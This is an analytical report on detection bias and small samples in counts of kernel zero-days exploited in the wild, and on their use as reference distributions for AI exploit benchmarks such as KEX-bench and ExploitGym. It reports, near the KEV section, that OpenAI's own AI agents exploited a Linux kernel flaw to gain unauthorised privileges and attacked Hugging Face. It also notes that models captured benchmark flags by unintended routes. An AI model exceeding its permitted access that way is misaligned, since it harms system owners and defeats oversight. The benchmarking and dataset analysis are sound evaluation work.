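# Detection bias and small samples in counts of kernel zero-days exploited in the wild

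## What zero-day counts record and why benchmark builders want them

A zero-day is a software vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Several organisations keep public lists of the zero-days that investigators have found in real attacks, and some publish yearly totals. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 for 2025, 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023 in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, the annual review from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). Only some of these cases concern the kernel, the core of an operating system. Researchers who build tests of kernel exploitation, including tests for AI systems, use those few to check whether their tasks resemble real attacks. The sample is small, and it is skewed because the cases come mostly from the products that investigators examine.

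### Kernels, footholds and exploit chains

The kernel manages memory and hardware and keeps programs apart from one another. Ordinary programs run with restricted privileges and must go through the kernel for anything sensitive. An attacker who has taken over a browser, a phone app or one account on a server can therefore touch only what that program or account can touch. Exploiting a kernel vulnerability removes that limit. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents reproducing known Linux bugs, attributes this to the kernel's monolithic design, in which one bug can compromise the whole system. Drivers, which operate particular hardware, often run with the kernel's privileges, so "kernel case" means a counted vulnerability in the kernel itself or in such a driver.

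Cloud operators run many customers' software on one computer in separate packages called containers. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* points out that these containers all share a single kernel with the host. An attacker inside one container can use a kernel flaw to take over the host and then reach the other containers.

An attacker usually needs some access to a device before exploiting a kernel vulnerability, so the kernel vulnerability tends to come late in an exploit chain, a sequence of vulnerabilities that together reach one goal. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a chain that Project Zero, Google's team for zero-day research, built against the Pixel 10 phone. A flaw in the Dolby audio decoder let the researchers into the phone without any action by its owner. A flaw in the driver for the video-processing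 chip then let them write to kernel memory. If criminals had done the same, a list of vulnerabilities could have gained two entries from one attack, one of them a kernel vulnerability.

The counts exclude Project Zero's demonstration because they cover only exploitation "in the wild", meaning in real attacks rather than research, contests or tests. They also separate zero-days from n-days, which attackers exploit after disclosure or a patch. An n-day can work just as well on the victim, because Linux fixes start in the main version of the kernel and must then reach Android and the server distributions. Pu and colleagues say this often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year.

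Definitions of a zero-day differ in borderline cases. GTIG defines one as a vulnerability "maliciously exploited in the wild before a patch was made publicly available", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero‑Day Attacks on Enterprise Software Reach Record High, Google Warns* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, defines zero-days as vulnerabilities exploited before the vendor knows of them. A bug that the vendor knows about and is still fixing when attacks begin is therefore a zero-day only under GTIG's definition.

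Including n-days in a count can also change the trend. Greig reports that GTIG's wider tally of exploited vulnerabilities reached 141 in the first eight months of 2026, already above the 127 for all of 2025. GTIG's researchers attribute the rise to faster exploitation of high-risk bugs "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

### What a benchmark of kernel exploitation measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In a kernel exploitation benchmark, the AI system typically starts each task with a vulnerable kernel running in a virtual machine and some information about the bug, and an automatic check tests whether its attempt worked. The criteria for success vary widely between benchmarks.

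Pu and colleagues required the least of their system, which had to trigger the bug, with a kernel crash as evidence. In single runs on 100 vulnerabilities, the stronger of their two models triggered 56. But a crash falls far short of control of the machine. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced KEX-bench, whose 45 tasks require a specific, controlled effect on the kernel, such as writing a value to an address, both chosen by the checker. Without a worked example to start from, the best combination of agent and model solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks.

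*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) requires complete privilege escalation. Each of its 193 Linux kernel tasks contains a secret string, the flag, which the agent can read only by escaping its restrictions at the kernel level. A second AI agent then checks that the attempt used the intended vulnerability. With a two-hour limit and the adjustable defences switched off, GPT-5.5 completed 22 kernel tasks, Claude Mythos Preview completed 12, and no other model completed more than one. Developers have since released stronger models than those in any of these studies, so the figures are a better guide to the tasks than to what current AI can do.

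Wang and colleagues treat success on the kernel as an especially important sign of advanced capability. Kernels are hard to exploit because their behaviour changes with the version and build options, many of the bugs depend on timing the attacker cannot fully control, and a crash leaves little to debug. It is therefore tempting to treat a kernel score as evidence about real attacks.

### kernelCTF as a source of tasks

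Many of the tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays outside researchers for working exploits against specified Linux kernel builds. It grew out of a reward scheme announced in *Trick & Treat!* (Vela, 2021). That scheme offered 31,337 dollars for a privilege escalation "in our lab environment" that used an already patched vulnerability, and 50,337 dollars for one that used an unpatched vulnerability or a new technique. Google launched kernelCTF under that name in June 2023, with a maximum of 133,337 dollars per submission, and moved the focus to the latest stable kernel and Google's own experimental defences (Google, 2023). The programme was designed to build and measure defences, not to sample what attackers do.

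The programme's rules, which Google revises from time to time, set three targets: a kernel from the current long-term-support line, a build with the experimental defences, and the kernels of the operating system Google uses for containers in its cloud. A researcher proves success by retrieving a flag. Only the first submission for a given vulnerability on a given target earns a reward, and Google pays only after the researcher has published the exploit with a detailed write-up. The rules call a bug a "0-day" if the main Linux source tree has no patch for it and nobody has disclosed it. This definition does not require an attack, so a kernelCTF 0-day may not be a zero-day in GTIG's sense.

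For someone assembling AI tests this is a very convenient archive. Pu and colleagues give three reasons for choosing it:

- Every entry is a bug that somebody has shown to be exploitable, whereas general lists of Linux vulnerabilities include many that are only potentially so.
- The public write-ups and exploit code provide a correct answer against which to check an agent's work.
- The disclosure dates run from 2023 to 2025, which lets testers compare bugs from before and after a model's training data ends.

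They could use 100 of the 116 available cases, dropping those that had no fix in the main Linux tree or whose kernel would not start in their set-up. Wang and colleagues took part of their kernel set from kernelCTF and the rest from syzbot, Google's automated bug-finding system for kernels. Jang and colleagues took some of their Linux material from the Google repository where kernelCTF researchers submit their exploits.

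Because the exploits are public, a model may have seen them in training, and Jang and colleagues say that both of their task settings have this problem. The mix of bugs is a bigger worry. Google reported in 2023 that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring, a Linux component for fast input and output, and that it had paid researchers about a million dollars for io_uring exploits alone. Later rules disabled io_uring on the long-term-support target. The share of io_uring bugs in the archive therefore depends partly on Google's settings and rewards, and it can shift even when attackers' behaviour doesn't change.

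Twelve of the 20 Linux vulnerabilities in KEX-bench are in two networking components, the packet filter and the traffic scheduler. None of the 20 is in a phone driver, and Wang and colleagues list Windows, iOS and Android among the targets that ExploitGym lacks. Yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that the GTIG review counted 15 zero-days in mobile operating systems in 2025, up from nine the year before. Anyone reading a kernel score will reasonably ask whether its tasks resemble real attacks, and the in-the-wild counts are the obvious place to check.

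### Three uses of a reference distribution

A reference distribution is the mix of real cases that a benchmark builder wants the tasks to resemble, or uses to weight them. In practice it is a table showing the share of cases in each group, or stratum, such as Windows drivers, Android graphics drivers and Linux servers. Builders use the table for coverage, weighting and prediction, which differ greatly in how much they require of the data.

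In a coverage check, the builder checks only whether the benchmark has tasks in each stratum that attackers are known to target. One well-documented case is enough to show that a stratum belongs in the benchmark. Small counts therefore do little harm, as long as the builder doesn't treat an empty stratum as proof that attackers don't target it.

To weight a benchmark by operating system, builders need each system's share of exploited zero-days, and the KEX-bench results show how much the weights can affect a score. When Jang and colleagues supplied a worked example for each bug, their best configuration solved 23 of 25 Linux tasks and 8 of 20 Windows tasks, or 69% of the whole set. That 69% weights each system by the number of tasks the builders made for it. With four-fifths of the weight on Windows, the same results yield 50%; with one-fifth, they yield 82%. Jang and colleagues warn that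 the two sets differ in task type, tools and access to source code, so the gap is weak evidence about the operating systems themselves. Even so, a builder who takes weights from a skewed count can shift the overall score by about thirty points with the same task results.

Prediction is the claim that a score indicates how well a system would do in real attacks. For this claim to hold, the benchmark needs the right share of tasks in each stratum, and solving those tasks has to correlate with exploiting real targets in that stratum, under the defences they run. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attempts with standard defences switched on, GPT-5.5's 22 kernel successes fell to 8 and Claude Mythos Preview's 12 fell to 3.

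Real attackers also choose their bugs. Across all of ExploitGym, including its browser and application tasks, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the vulnerability it had been given. It captured the other 90 by other routes, which the scoring rules discount but a real attacker could also use. A score weighted by past cases estimates how often the system can exploit bugs like those, but an attacker equipped with the system could well succeed more often. Using the score to predict future attacks also requires the mix of targets to stay roughly the same, which past cases cannot guarantee.

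### How a case gets into the count

All of this assumes that the count reflects what attackers do. A vulnerability is counted only if someone uses it in an attack and someone else notices. That second person must also recognise an exploit for an unknown bug, where a less experienced observer might see only an unexplained crash. The vendor or investigator must then state publicly that attackers exploited the bug, because otherwise its patch looks like any other fix. The case must also meet the dataset's rules on products, dates and definitions. If any of these conditions isn't met, the case is left out, and the dataset doesn't show that it is missing.

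When Google Project Zero first shared its spreadsheet of in-the-wild cases, it called the rate at which zero-day exploits go undetected a key "unknown parameter" in security and advised readers to treat each entry as a failure by the attacker. Attackers whose exploits are never detected don't appear in the spreadsheet, and they may well be the most careful ones.

Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. The GTIG review recorded only eight browser zero-days for 2025, a historical low. Infosecurity Magazine reports GTIG's two explanations, that browsers have become more secure and that attackers have become better at hiding. Both could be true, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (Tarre, 2026) also reports GTIG's caution that it can count only the cases it has tracked and may revise the numbers when older attacks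 surface.

### Bias and sampling error

The share of each kind of case in a count can be wrong because of bias or sampling error. Bias occurs when some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter the list. Even if every kind is equally likely to enter, chance can greatly distort the shares when few cases are seen, which is sampling error.

Suppose that over some period attackers use 100 zero-days in Windows drivers and 100 in phone drivers, and investigators detect 40 of the Windows ones and 10 of the phone ones. Windows drivers would then account for 80% of the recorded zero-days but only half of those used. If the list doubled in length, it would have roughly 80 Windows zero-days and 20 phone ones, so the Windows share would still be 80%.

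Now suppose that investigators notice one in ten on both platforms. The list should hold about ten of each, but a split of 13 and 7 would not be unusual. With 20 cases, the standard error of the Windows share (the typical size of a chance error) is about 11 percentage points. With 80 cases it is between 5 and 6, and it keeps shrinking as the list grows. The error in real lists is somewhat larger, because this calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Google Project Zero noted that discoveries often cluster, with a whole exploit chain found on the same date. Twenty cases from eight investigations therefore carry less information than twenty unrelated ones.

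Collecting more data of the same kind reduces sampling error but not detection bias. Google Project Zero expected detection rates to differ substantially between platforms, such as mobile and desktop, and concluded that its data could not be used to compare platforms directly. Benchmark builders need that comparison to set weights. Ten more years of the same spreadsheet would narrow the interval around a platform's estimated share, but the estimate would still be biased. Correcting it requires information from outside the list, starting with who detected each case and which systems hardly anyone examines.

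## Choosing a dataset and reading its inclusion rules

A list of zero-days can leave out a publicly known kernel attack because of its inclusion rules, even when detection worked. Whoever keeps the list decides which products it covers, what counts as a zero-day and what evidence is good enough. Benchmark builders have three main public sources. Two come from Google and are the spreadsheet that Project Zero started and GTIG's annual reviews. The third is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps so that federal agencies know what to patch.

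### Project Zero's spreadsheet

According to its cover page, Project Zero's *0day "In the Wild"* includes a vulnerability if somebody detected it in real attacks on users while it was "not known to the public or the vendor". Coverage starts on 15 July 2014, the day Google announced Project Zero. The data come from public sources, which the team links to without endorsing.

The scope rule probably affects which kernel cases appear more than any other inclusion rule. Project Zero generally includes only products that it has already researched or expects to research soon. A kernel bug in an obscure firewall could therefore be missing even if its discoverers published everything they knew. An empty row may mean that nobody saw an attack, or that Project Zero would not have recorded one. Statisticians call the second case a structural zero, and more years of data collected under the same rule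 will not fill it.

Project Zero also excludes exploits for software whose maker had explicitly ended support by the time the exploit became known. Its example is an exploit for the web server in Windows Server 2003 that became known in 2017. The same rule would exclude an attack on an unsupported phone kernel, however many people still used the phone.

Project Zero's list also excludes flaws that attackers began exploiting after disclosure but before users could get a patch. These flaws fit GTIG's definition of a zero-day, which depends only on whether a patch was available. Linux came close to such a case in October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* reports that a working exploit for a networking flaw became public before the flaw had a merged fix or a CVE identifier, the standard reference number for a vulnerability. Nobody had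 reported attacks by 24 October. If attackers had started using the exploit the next day, the flaw would have been a zero-day by GTIG's definition but ineligible for Project Zero's list.

Project Zero's list also includes exploits found in leaks rather than attacks, if their form suggests with high confidence that somebody probably used them. It cites the leaks from Equation Group, a hacking group widely linked to US intelligence, and from Hacking Team, an Italian seller of surveillance software. These cases qualify without anyone having detected an attack, and a single leak can add several at once. Anyone estimating detection rates should mark them separately.

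Project Zero enters a discovery date only when the reporter gives an exact one, so it records no date for a report that says "late April". An analysis by month or year will omit those cases without warning unless whoever builds it fills in rough dates from the original reports.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the sheet. In *The ups and downs of 0-days*, Stone (2023) announced in July 2023 that the programme had moved from Project Zero to Google's Threat Analysis Group, which would combine vulnerability analysis with detection and the tracking of attackers. She did not say what would happen to the spreadsheet. Its cover page gives 20 April 2023 as the last update, and a copy stored in July 2024 still had that date. Google Project Zero's introduction, with its link to the sheet, was online in June 2026, but that does not show that the sheet was being maintained.

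A dataset's cover page can be out of date even when people are still adding rows. Sorting the rows by discovery date shows where they become sparse, and it is sensible to end the analysis there because sparse later years are weak evidence that attacks declined.

The status of the root cause analyses, the technical write-ups that explain which bug an exploit used, is just as unclear. When Google Project Zero released the sheet, it reported that 86% of the listed vulnerabilities had a detailed analysis. People counting kernel zero-days rely on these analyses to tell a kernel bug from a bug elsewhere in the operating system, so they should recalculate the share for the period they use.

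### GTIG's annual reviews

GTIG covers a wider range of products than the spreadsheet. Of the 90 zero-days Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025, 43 were in enterprise software and appliances, many of them security and networking products. The team combined its own research with outside reports it considered reliable, but says it could not independently confirm all of them. It also says its trends are based on detected and disclosed zero-days.

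Each annual total counts the vulnerabilities disclosed in that year, regardless of when the attacks took place. The kernel flaw in an exploit chain can therefore fall in a different year's total from the flaw that let the attacker in. GTIG saw one Android chain that combined flaws in the Chrome browser (with an identifier from 2024), Qualcomm's graphics library (2025) and Qualcomm's graphics driver (2023).

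Counting vulnerabilities rather than attacks also affects the trend. Two of the reasons Charrier and colleagues give for the rise in mobile zero-days in 2025 are that several chains contained three or more vulnerabilities, and that researchers recovered more complete chains than in earlier years, when they had sometimes found only part of a chain. Both can raise the total without any increase in attacks.

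Desktop and mobile operating systems together accounted for 33 of the 100 zero-days in 2023, 31 of the 78 in 2024 and 39 of the 90 in 2025. GTIG gives no figure for kernels, and the operating system figure is a poor substitute. It includes flaws outside the kernel, such as one in the Android component that runs apps. It may also miss some kernel flaws, because GTIG could well count a bug in a firewall's kernel as an enterprise case.

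A list of all 90 cases would let readers settle such questions themselves. The review instead presents its data as totals and charts, with identifiers for the vulnerabilities it discusses, so readers can't regroup the cases. For example, subtracting the 15 mobile cases from the 39 operating system cases leaves 24 desktop cases in 2025, but Charrier and colleagues put desktop cases at between 16 and 23 a year. The range may describe earlier years, or they may have classed one case differently, but readers would need the full list to check.

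A builder also cannot join the two Google series. Stone counted 41 zero-days for 2022. Charrier and colleagues write that annual totals have stayed between 60 and 100 for the past five years, a period that includes 2022, so the two counts for that year differ by at least 19. Some of the difference may be cases that came to light later, but I expect Project Zero's narrower scope to account for much of it. A graph that used Project Zero's series up to 2022 and GTIG's from 2023 would show a jump caused largely by the change of source.

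### What CISA's catalogue records

Of the three sources, only KEV is plainly still growing from week to week. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) reported three additions in late November 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions that year up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. GTIG's total for 2025 was 90. Much of the gap arises because KEV lists exploited vulnerabilities whether or not a patch existed when attackers exploited them.

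CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear action that the affected organisation can take. The Linux flaw from October 2026 could not have qualified on the day its exploit became public, even with attacks under way, because it had no CVE identifier.

CISA defines exploitation broadly enough to include failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, which are decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers. It excludes scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code. Project Zero requires real attacks against users, so an exploit seen only on a honeypot could enter KEV and stay off the spreadsheet.

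The remedy doesn't have to be a patch either. One of the November additions was a flaw in an abandoned component for older websites. Help Net Security thought a fix was unlikely because nobody had updated the project for many years, and users were advised to replace the component. Project Zero's rule on unsupported software would probably exclude such a case.

CISA often does not publish its evidence of exploitation. The trade news site SecurityWeek noticed that some listed flaws had no public reports of malicious exploitation. CISA told the site that attackers had exploited every vulnerability in the catalogue in real attacks. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it or tell from a listing alone when the attacks began.

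### The kernel entries of 2026

By the end of August 2026 the catalogue held more than two dozen Linux kernel vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*. The entries from 2026 suggest that many of these were not zero-days, or at least that nobody can show they were, which limits the list's usefulness as a sample.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a logic flaw in the kernel's cryptographic code that lets an ordinary local user take full control of a machine. Its discoverers published their account in the last week of April. On 1 May, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list that CISA had listed it that day. The Hacker News reported that three kernel versions already had fixes, a working exploit was public, and CISA had given no details of the attacks. Microsoft's researchers had seen "preliminary testing activity" and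 expected more exploitation within days.

On this evidence, Copy Fail is an n-day. The flaw was nine years old when it became public, so somebody may have exploited it earlier without being noticed, but nothing in these reports suggests that anyone did. The distinction matters to a benchmark builder because running a published exploit takes much less work than finding the bug and building the exploit alone, and a reference distribution that counts Copy Fail as a zero-day mixes the two.

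The data fields do little to separate zero-days from other exploited vulnerabilities. GCVE (2026), another public vulnerability database, reproduces CISA's Copy Fail entry, including the product, the type of weakness, the date of listing, the patching deadline and whether CISA knows of any use in ransomware campaigns. The entry doesn't give the date of the first attack or mark whether the vulnerability was a zero-day. Anyone counting zero-days must therefore look up the date of the fix and the date of the earliest known attack for each vulnerability. If the attack date is missing, zero-day status is best recorded as "unknown".

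The GCVE record also shows a risk of using several lists at once. It classes the evidence as "successful exploitation" with a confidence of 0.80, but its only evidence is CISA's listing, and CISA also accepts failed attempts as grounds for listing. Two lists that both contain Copy Fail are therefore not two independent confirmations. Errors can also spread from one list to another. The record gives the weakness number as CWE-699, while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) gives CWE-669 for a weakness of the same name. Sorting bugs by the record's number would put Copy Fail in the wrong group.

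CVE-2022-0492 is a flaw in control groups, the kernel feature that limits the resources a set of processes can use. It can let an attacker escape from a container. SC Media (2026) reported that CISA had added it to KEV with a deadline of 5 June 2026, about four years after the flaw got its identifier. Cyber Security News' *CISA Warns of Linux Kernel Improper Authentication Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (2026) reported no confirmed link to ransomware campaigns and described no particular attack.

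Attackers may have used this flaw for years, or only started shortly before the listing. Sorting KEV by listing date puts it in 2026, and sorting by identifier puts it in 2022, but we can't tell from either year when the attacks happened. Yearly counts of KEV entries mostly reflect CISA's own activity, so I would not use them to measure a trend in kernel attacks.

On 18 September 2026, CISA added three Linux kernel flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. They affect the code that receives encrypted network traffic (CVE-2025-39682), a packet filter for network bridges (CVE-2026-53266) and the kernel's cryptographic sockets (CVE-2025-39964). The Hacker News found no details of how attackers were using the flaws or whether they were chaining them together (*CISA Flags Three Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026). All three already had patches, and TechRadar found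 no separate reports of attacks (*Linux users beware*, 2026).

Both outlets treated new advisories from Red Hat, a major Linux distributor, as confirmation of real attacks. But the sentence they quote mentions only "known public exploits leveraging this vulnerability", which could mean that somebody had published exploit code. CISA does not count that as exploitation. It presumably had better evidence of its own, but outsiders know of no attack behind the three confirmed listings.

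It isn't clear that all three flaws belong in a benchmark of privilege escalation. The Hacker News describes only the packet filter flaw as a way to gain privileges, and the others as ways to leak memory, crash the system or corrupt encrypted data. But TechRadar suggests that the socket flaw could give an attacker privileges too. Anyone building a test such as ExploitGym, which requires a complete escalation, would need to settle this before giving the cases any weight.

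Deadlines could also mislead if used as weights, because a shorter deadline after June may reflect CISA's new patching rules as much as a more serious flaw. Agencies had 14 days to fix Copy Fail and three days to fix the September flaws, which TechRadar took as a sign that the latter were extremely dangerous. Between the two, on 10 June, CISA (2026) announced that priorities would depend on a system's exposure, a flaw's KEV status, how easily attackers could automate the exploit and how much control it would give them.

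The most informative kernel entry of the year was Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), a privilege escalation flaw that became public in May and that CISA listed on 28 October. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that the security company Dream found traces of a campaign by a suspected China-linked attacker, who had combined Fragnesia with two flaws in the PHP web language to take over 25 machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* identifies them as 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and a management server. Palo Alto's research team, Unit 42, said on 29 October that it had verified Dream's findings. The company published an advisory on its own fixes for the kernel flaw on 25 November.

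Fragnesia does not meet Project Zero's definition, because it had been public since May. Under GTIG's definition, its status depends on whose patch counts. A fix in Linux itself before the attacks would make it an n-day. But Palo Alto's customers had no fix for the kernel flaw in their firewall software until after the attacks, although the vendor's earlier PHP fixes did block this attack path. Stone described a similar problem on Android, where patches took so long to reach phones that attackers could use n-days as if they were zero-days. A dataset builder has to decide whether the zero-day period ends with the kernel's fix or the product's, and apply the same rule to every case.

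One unusual entry involves a company's own AI agents rather than an outside attacker. SecurityWeek reports that on 19 July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents exploited an already public Linux kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362) to gain unauthorised privileges on OpenAI's systems, around the time that other OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. CISA listed the flaw on 27 August, according to Security NEXT's *米当局、悪用カタログにLinux脆弱性など3件を追加* (2026), a Japanese news report. SecurityWeek found no other reports of attackers using it.

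Project Zero's definition excludes the case because the flaw was public. GTIG's probably does too, since it requires malicious exploitation in the wild, and agents loose inside their own developer's network don't clearly meet that requirement. CISA's criteria require reliable evidence that "an actor" ran malicious code without the system owner's permission, so an AI agent might qualify if software can be an actor. The case is a weaker match for CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that established the catalogue, which refers to exploitation "by a threat actor".

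The case also makes the comparison partly circular for a benchmark of AI systems. The builder wants to know whether the benchmark's tasks resemble what attackers do, but the "attacker" in this case is the kind of system being tested. I would keep the case in the table with a label and leave it out of the weights.

### Which source suits which question

The table compares the three sources on the points that decide what a builder can do with them.

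| Source | Unit | Scope | Zero-day test | Case-level access | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero's spreadsheet | Vulnerability | Supported products that the team researches or soon will, from July 2014 | Unknown to the public and the vendor when detected | Yes, with links to public analyses | Cover page dated 20 April 2023; later upkeep unclear |
| GTIG's annual reviews | Vulnerability, by year of disclosure | Consumer and enterprise products | Exploited before a patch was public | Totals, charts and named examples | March 2026, for cases up to the end of 2025 |
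| CISA's KEV catalogue | Vulnerability with a CVE identifier | Any product with a clear remedy | None | Yes, often without details of the attacks | Still growing in late November 2026 |

KEV is the best place to start for a coverage check. It is current and covers many products, and a builder who only wants to know whether attackers have ever exploited a given part of the kernel may not care whether a patch existed. Entries with a documented attack, such as Fragnesia, deserve more trust than entries without one.

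Weights for a zero-day benchmark require a dataset that lists individual cases and applies a zero-day test, and only Project Zero's spreadsheet does both. Weights based on it will reflect the products that Project Zero chose to follow, in the years before the entries become sparse. To extend the weights to later years, a benchmark builder can take candidates from KEV and the examples in GTIG's reviews, then check each one against a single written definition. This is slow, but there are few enough kernel cases for one person to do it.

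GTIG's totals are better for questions about zero-days as a whole, such as how many became known in a year or how they divide between consumer and enterprise products. They cannot provide weights for Android drivers or Linux servers, because GTIG doesn't break them down that far.

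## Building a table of kernel cases

Google's spreadsheet has no column that separates kernel flaws from other flaws. Gigasheet's *Zero Days in the Wild*, a third-party copy with 312 vulnerabilities, lists each one's vendor, product, bug type, dates and reporter, so a flaw in the Android kernel can look much like a flaw in an ordinary Android service. A benchmark builder has to read about each operating system case and decide whether it is a kernel case. For 2021 alone, defensible rules for that decision give from 7 to 19 kernel cases.

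### Where the kernel ends

A narrow definition counts only flaws in the core of each operating system: the main Linux source tree (upstream Linux), Apple's XNU (the kernel of iOS and macOS), and the NT kernel in Windows. A wide definition counts every flaw in code that runs with kernel privileges. It also includes the graphics drivers that chip makers supply for Android phones, Apple's own drivers, and Windows components such as Win32k, which handles windows and graphics. An attacker who exploits such a driver can often take control of the whole device, so the wide definition suits most questions about attacks.

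The narrow definition also covers different components on different systems. Upstream Linux contains many drivers, so a flaw in its sound driver counts. But a flaw in the driver for NTFS, the main Windows file system, doesn't count, because Microsoft keeps that driver separate from the NT kernel. This makes the definition a poor basis for comparing platforms, though it is still useful for checking a benchmark built from upstream Linux bugs, such as one based on kernelCTF.

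Authors sometimes switch between broader and narrower meanings of "kernel". In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone calls the graphics code on Android a "GPU kernel driver", but a few paragraphs later she counts only upstream Linux bugs among the Android zero-days that "target the kernel". Anyone who copies a kernel figure from a report should check which cases its author included.

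Under either definition, the best way to classify a case is by where the flawed code runs, because product names can mislead. Charrier and colleagues describe two flaws in Android graphics software, CVE-2025-27038 for Adreno chips and CVE-2025-6558 for Mali chips. Both are in libraries that run inside ordinary programs, so neither is a kernel case, although a search for "GPU" (graphics processing unit) would find them.

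The way attackers reach or use a flaw can also be a misleading guide to whether it is a kernel case. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes CVE-2021-28310 as a flaw in a library of Desktop Window Manager, an ordinary Windows process. Attackers could reach it through an interface that a kernel driver provides, but the flaw wasn't in the driver. CVE-2022-22706 is a kernel case because the flaw is in the Mali kernel driver. In an attack on Samsung phones that Jenkins (2023) analysed, however, the attackers used it to gain control of a more privileged ordinary process, and then used other flaws against the kernel.

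The way a driver is packaged is an unreliable guide to whether its bugs are kernel cases, because packaging changes. *The Doom of Device Drivers* (Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues, 2025) explains that phone makers used to build chip makers' drivers into the kernel file. Phones with kernel version 5.10 or later must use a common kernel that Google builds, and they load those drivers as separate modules. A rule that counted only code in the kernel file would drop a graphics driver from the count when a phone maker moved to the new system, even though the driver's privileges had not changed.

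The privileges of IOMobileFrameBuffer, the Apple component that manages the screen's frame buffer, changed between iPhone models. Stone writes that it was a kernel driver on the iPhone 11 (A13 chip) and earlier models. From the A14 chip onwards, it runs on a separate coprocessor. A single CVE identifier can therefore refer to a flaw that is in the kernel on an older iPhone and in a coprocessor on a newer one.

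Knowing which phones the exploit targeted would solve this problem, but that information is seldom available. Stone could find public exploit samples for only 5 of the 58 zero-days in her review. Without a sample, someone building the table can include IOMobileFrameBuffer in the wide count, mark it as dependent on hardware, and report the total with and without it. The case for including it weakens as fewer of the iPhones in use have the older design.

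### The 2021 cases, counted by CVE

Seven of Stone's 58 zero-days affected Android, and all seven are kernel cases under the wide definition. Three were in Qualcomm's Adreno GPU driver, two in Arm's Mali GPU driver, and two in upstream Linux. Stone did not find the emphasis on graphics surprising. Android phones run many kernel versions with many manufacturers' changes, but most of them have an Adreno or a Mali GPU, so an attacker can cover most of the market with two exploits.

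The narrow definition removes the graphics drivers and leaves two cases. Its effect on the longer record is even greater. Project Zero's spreadsheet listed only six Android zero-days since 2014 when The Record (2021) consulted it in May 2021. Five were in graphics drivers. The sixth, CVE-2019-2215, is the only one that meets the narrow definition. It was in Binder, the part of the kernel that carries messages between Android processes.

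A copy of Stone's component list in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has four Apple kernel CVEs. CVE-2021-1782 and CVE-2021-30869 are in XNU's code for communication between processes, the first on iOS and the second on macOS. CVE-2021-30807 and CVE-2021-30883 are in IOMobileFrameBuffer. Two more Apple zero-days were outside the kernel, in image-processing and telephone software.

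Stone counted ten Windows zero-days in seven components, two of them in Win32k. Digital Trends, reporting on her list, names the NT kernel as a separate component from Win32k, which supports keeping them apart here. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft July 2021 Patch Tuesday* (2021) lists two NT kernel flaws, CVE-2021-31979 and CVE-2021-33771, as exploited and says they let attackers gain privileges. Heimdal Security describes two more flaws, CVE-2021-31955, which leaks information from the Windows kernel, and CVE-2021-31956, which lets an attacker gain privileges through NTFS. With the two in Win32k, that makes six Windows kernel cases under the wide definition.

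| Platform and component | CVE identifiers | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android: Adreno GPU driver | CVE-2020-11261, CVE-2021-1905, CVE-2021-1906 | 0 | 3 |
| Android: Mali GPU driver | CVE-2021-28663, CVE-2021-28664 | 0 | 2 |
| Android: upstream Linux | CVE-2021-0920, CVE-2021-1048 | 2 | 2 |
| Apple: XNU | CVE-2021-1782, CVE-2021-30869 | 2 | 2 |
| Apple: IOMobileFrameBuffer | CVE-2021-30807, CVE-2021-30883 | 0 | 2 |
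| Windows: NT kernel | CVE-2021-31955, CVE-2021-31979, CVE-2021-33771 | 3 | 3 |
| Windows: Win32k | CVE-2021-1732, CVE-2021-40449 | 0 | 2 |
| Windows: NTFS | CVE-2021-31956 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **17** |

Kernel cases were 12% of the year's zero-days under the narrow definition and 29% under the wide one. The choice of definition also changes the weights within the kernel group. Under the wide definition, Android's share rises from 29% to 41% and Windows's share falls from 43% to 35%. Mobile graphics drivers rise from zero to 29%, so anyone who took weights from the narrow table would give no weight to the component that Android attackers used most that year.

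The narrow definition would leave out every Win32k zero-day, so the size of the gap depends on the year. Win32k accounted for 75% of Windows zero-days in 2019 but only 20% in 2021. Stone had expected the decline because most of the 2019 Win32k exploits worked only on older versions of Windows. Microsoft had put more work into protecting Win32k in Windows 10, and the older versions were reaching the end of support.

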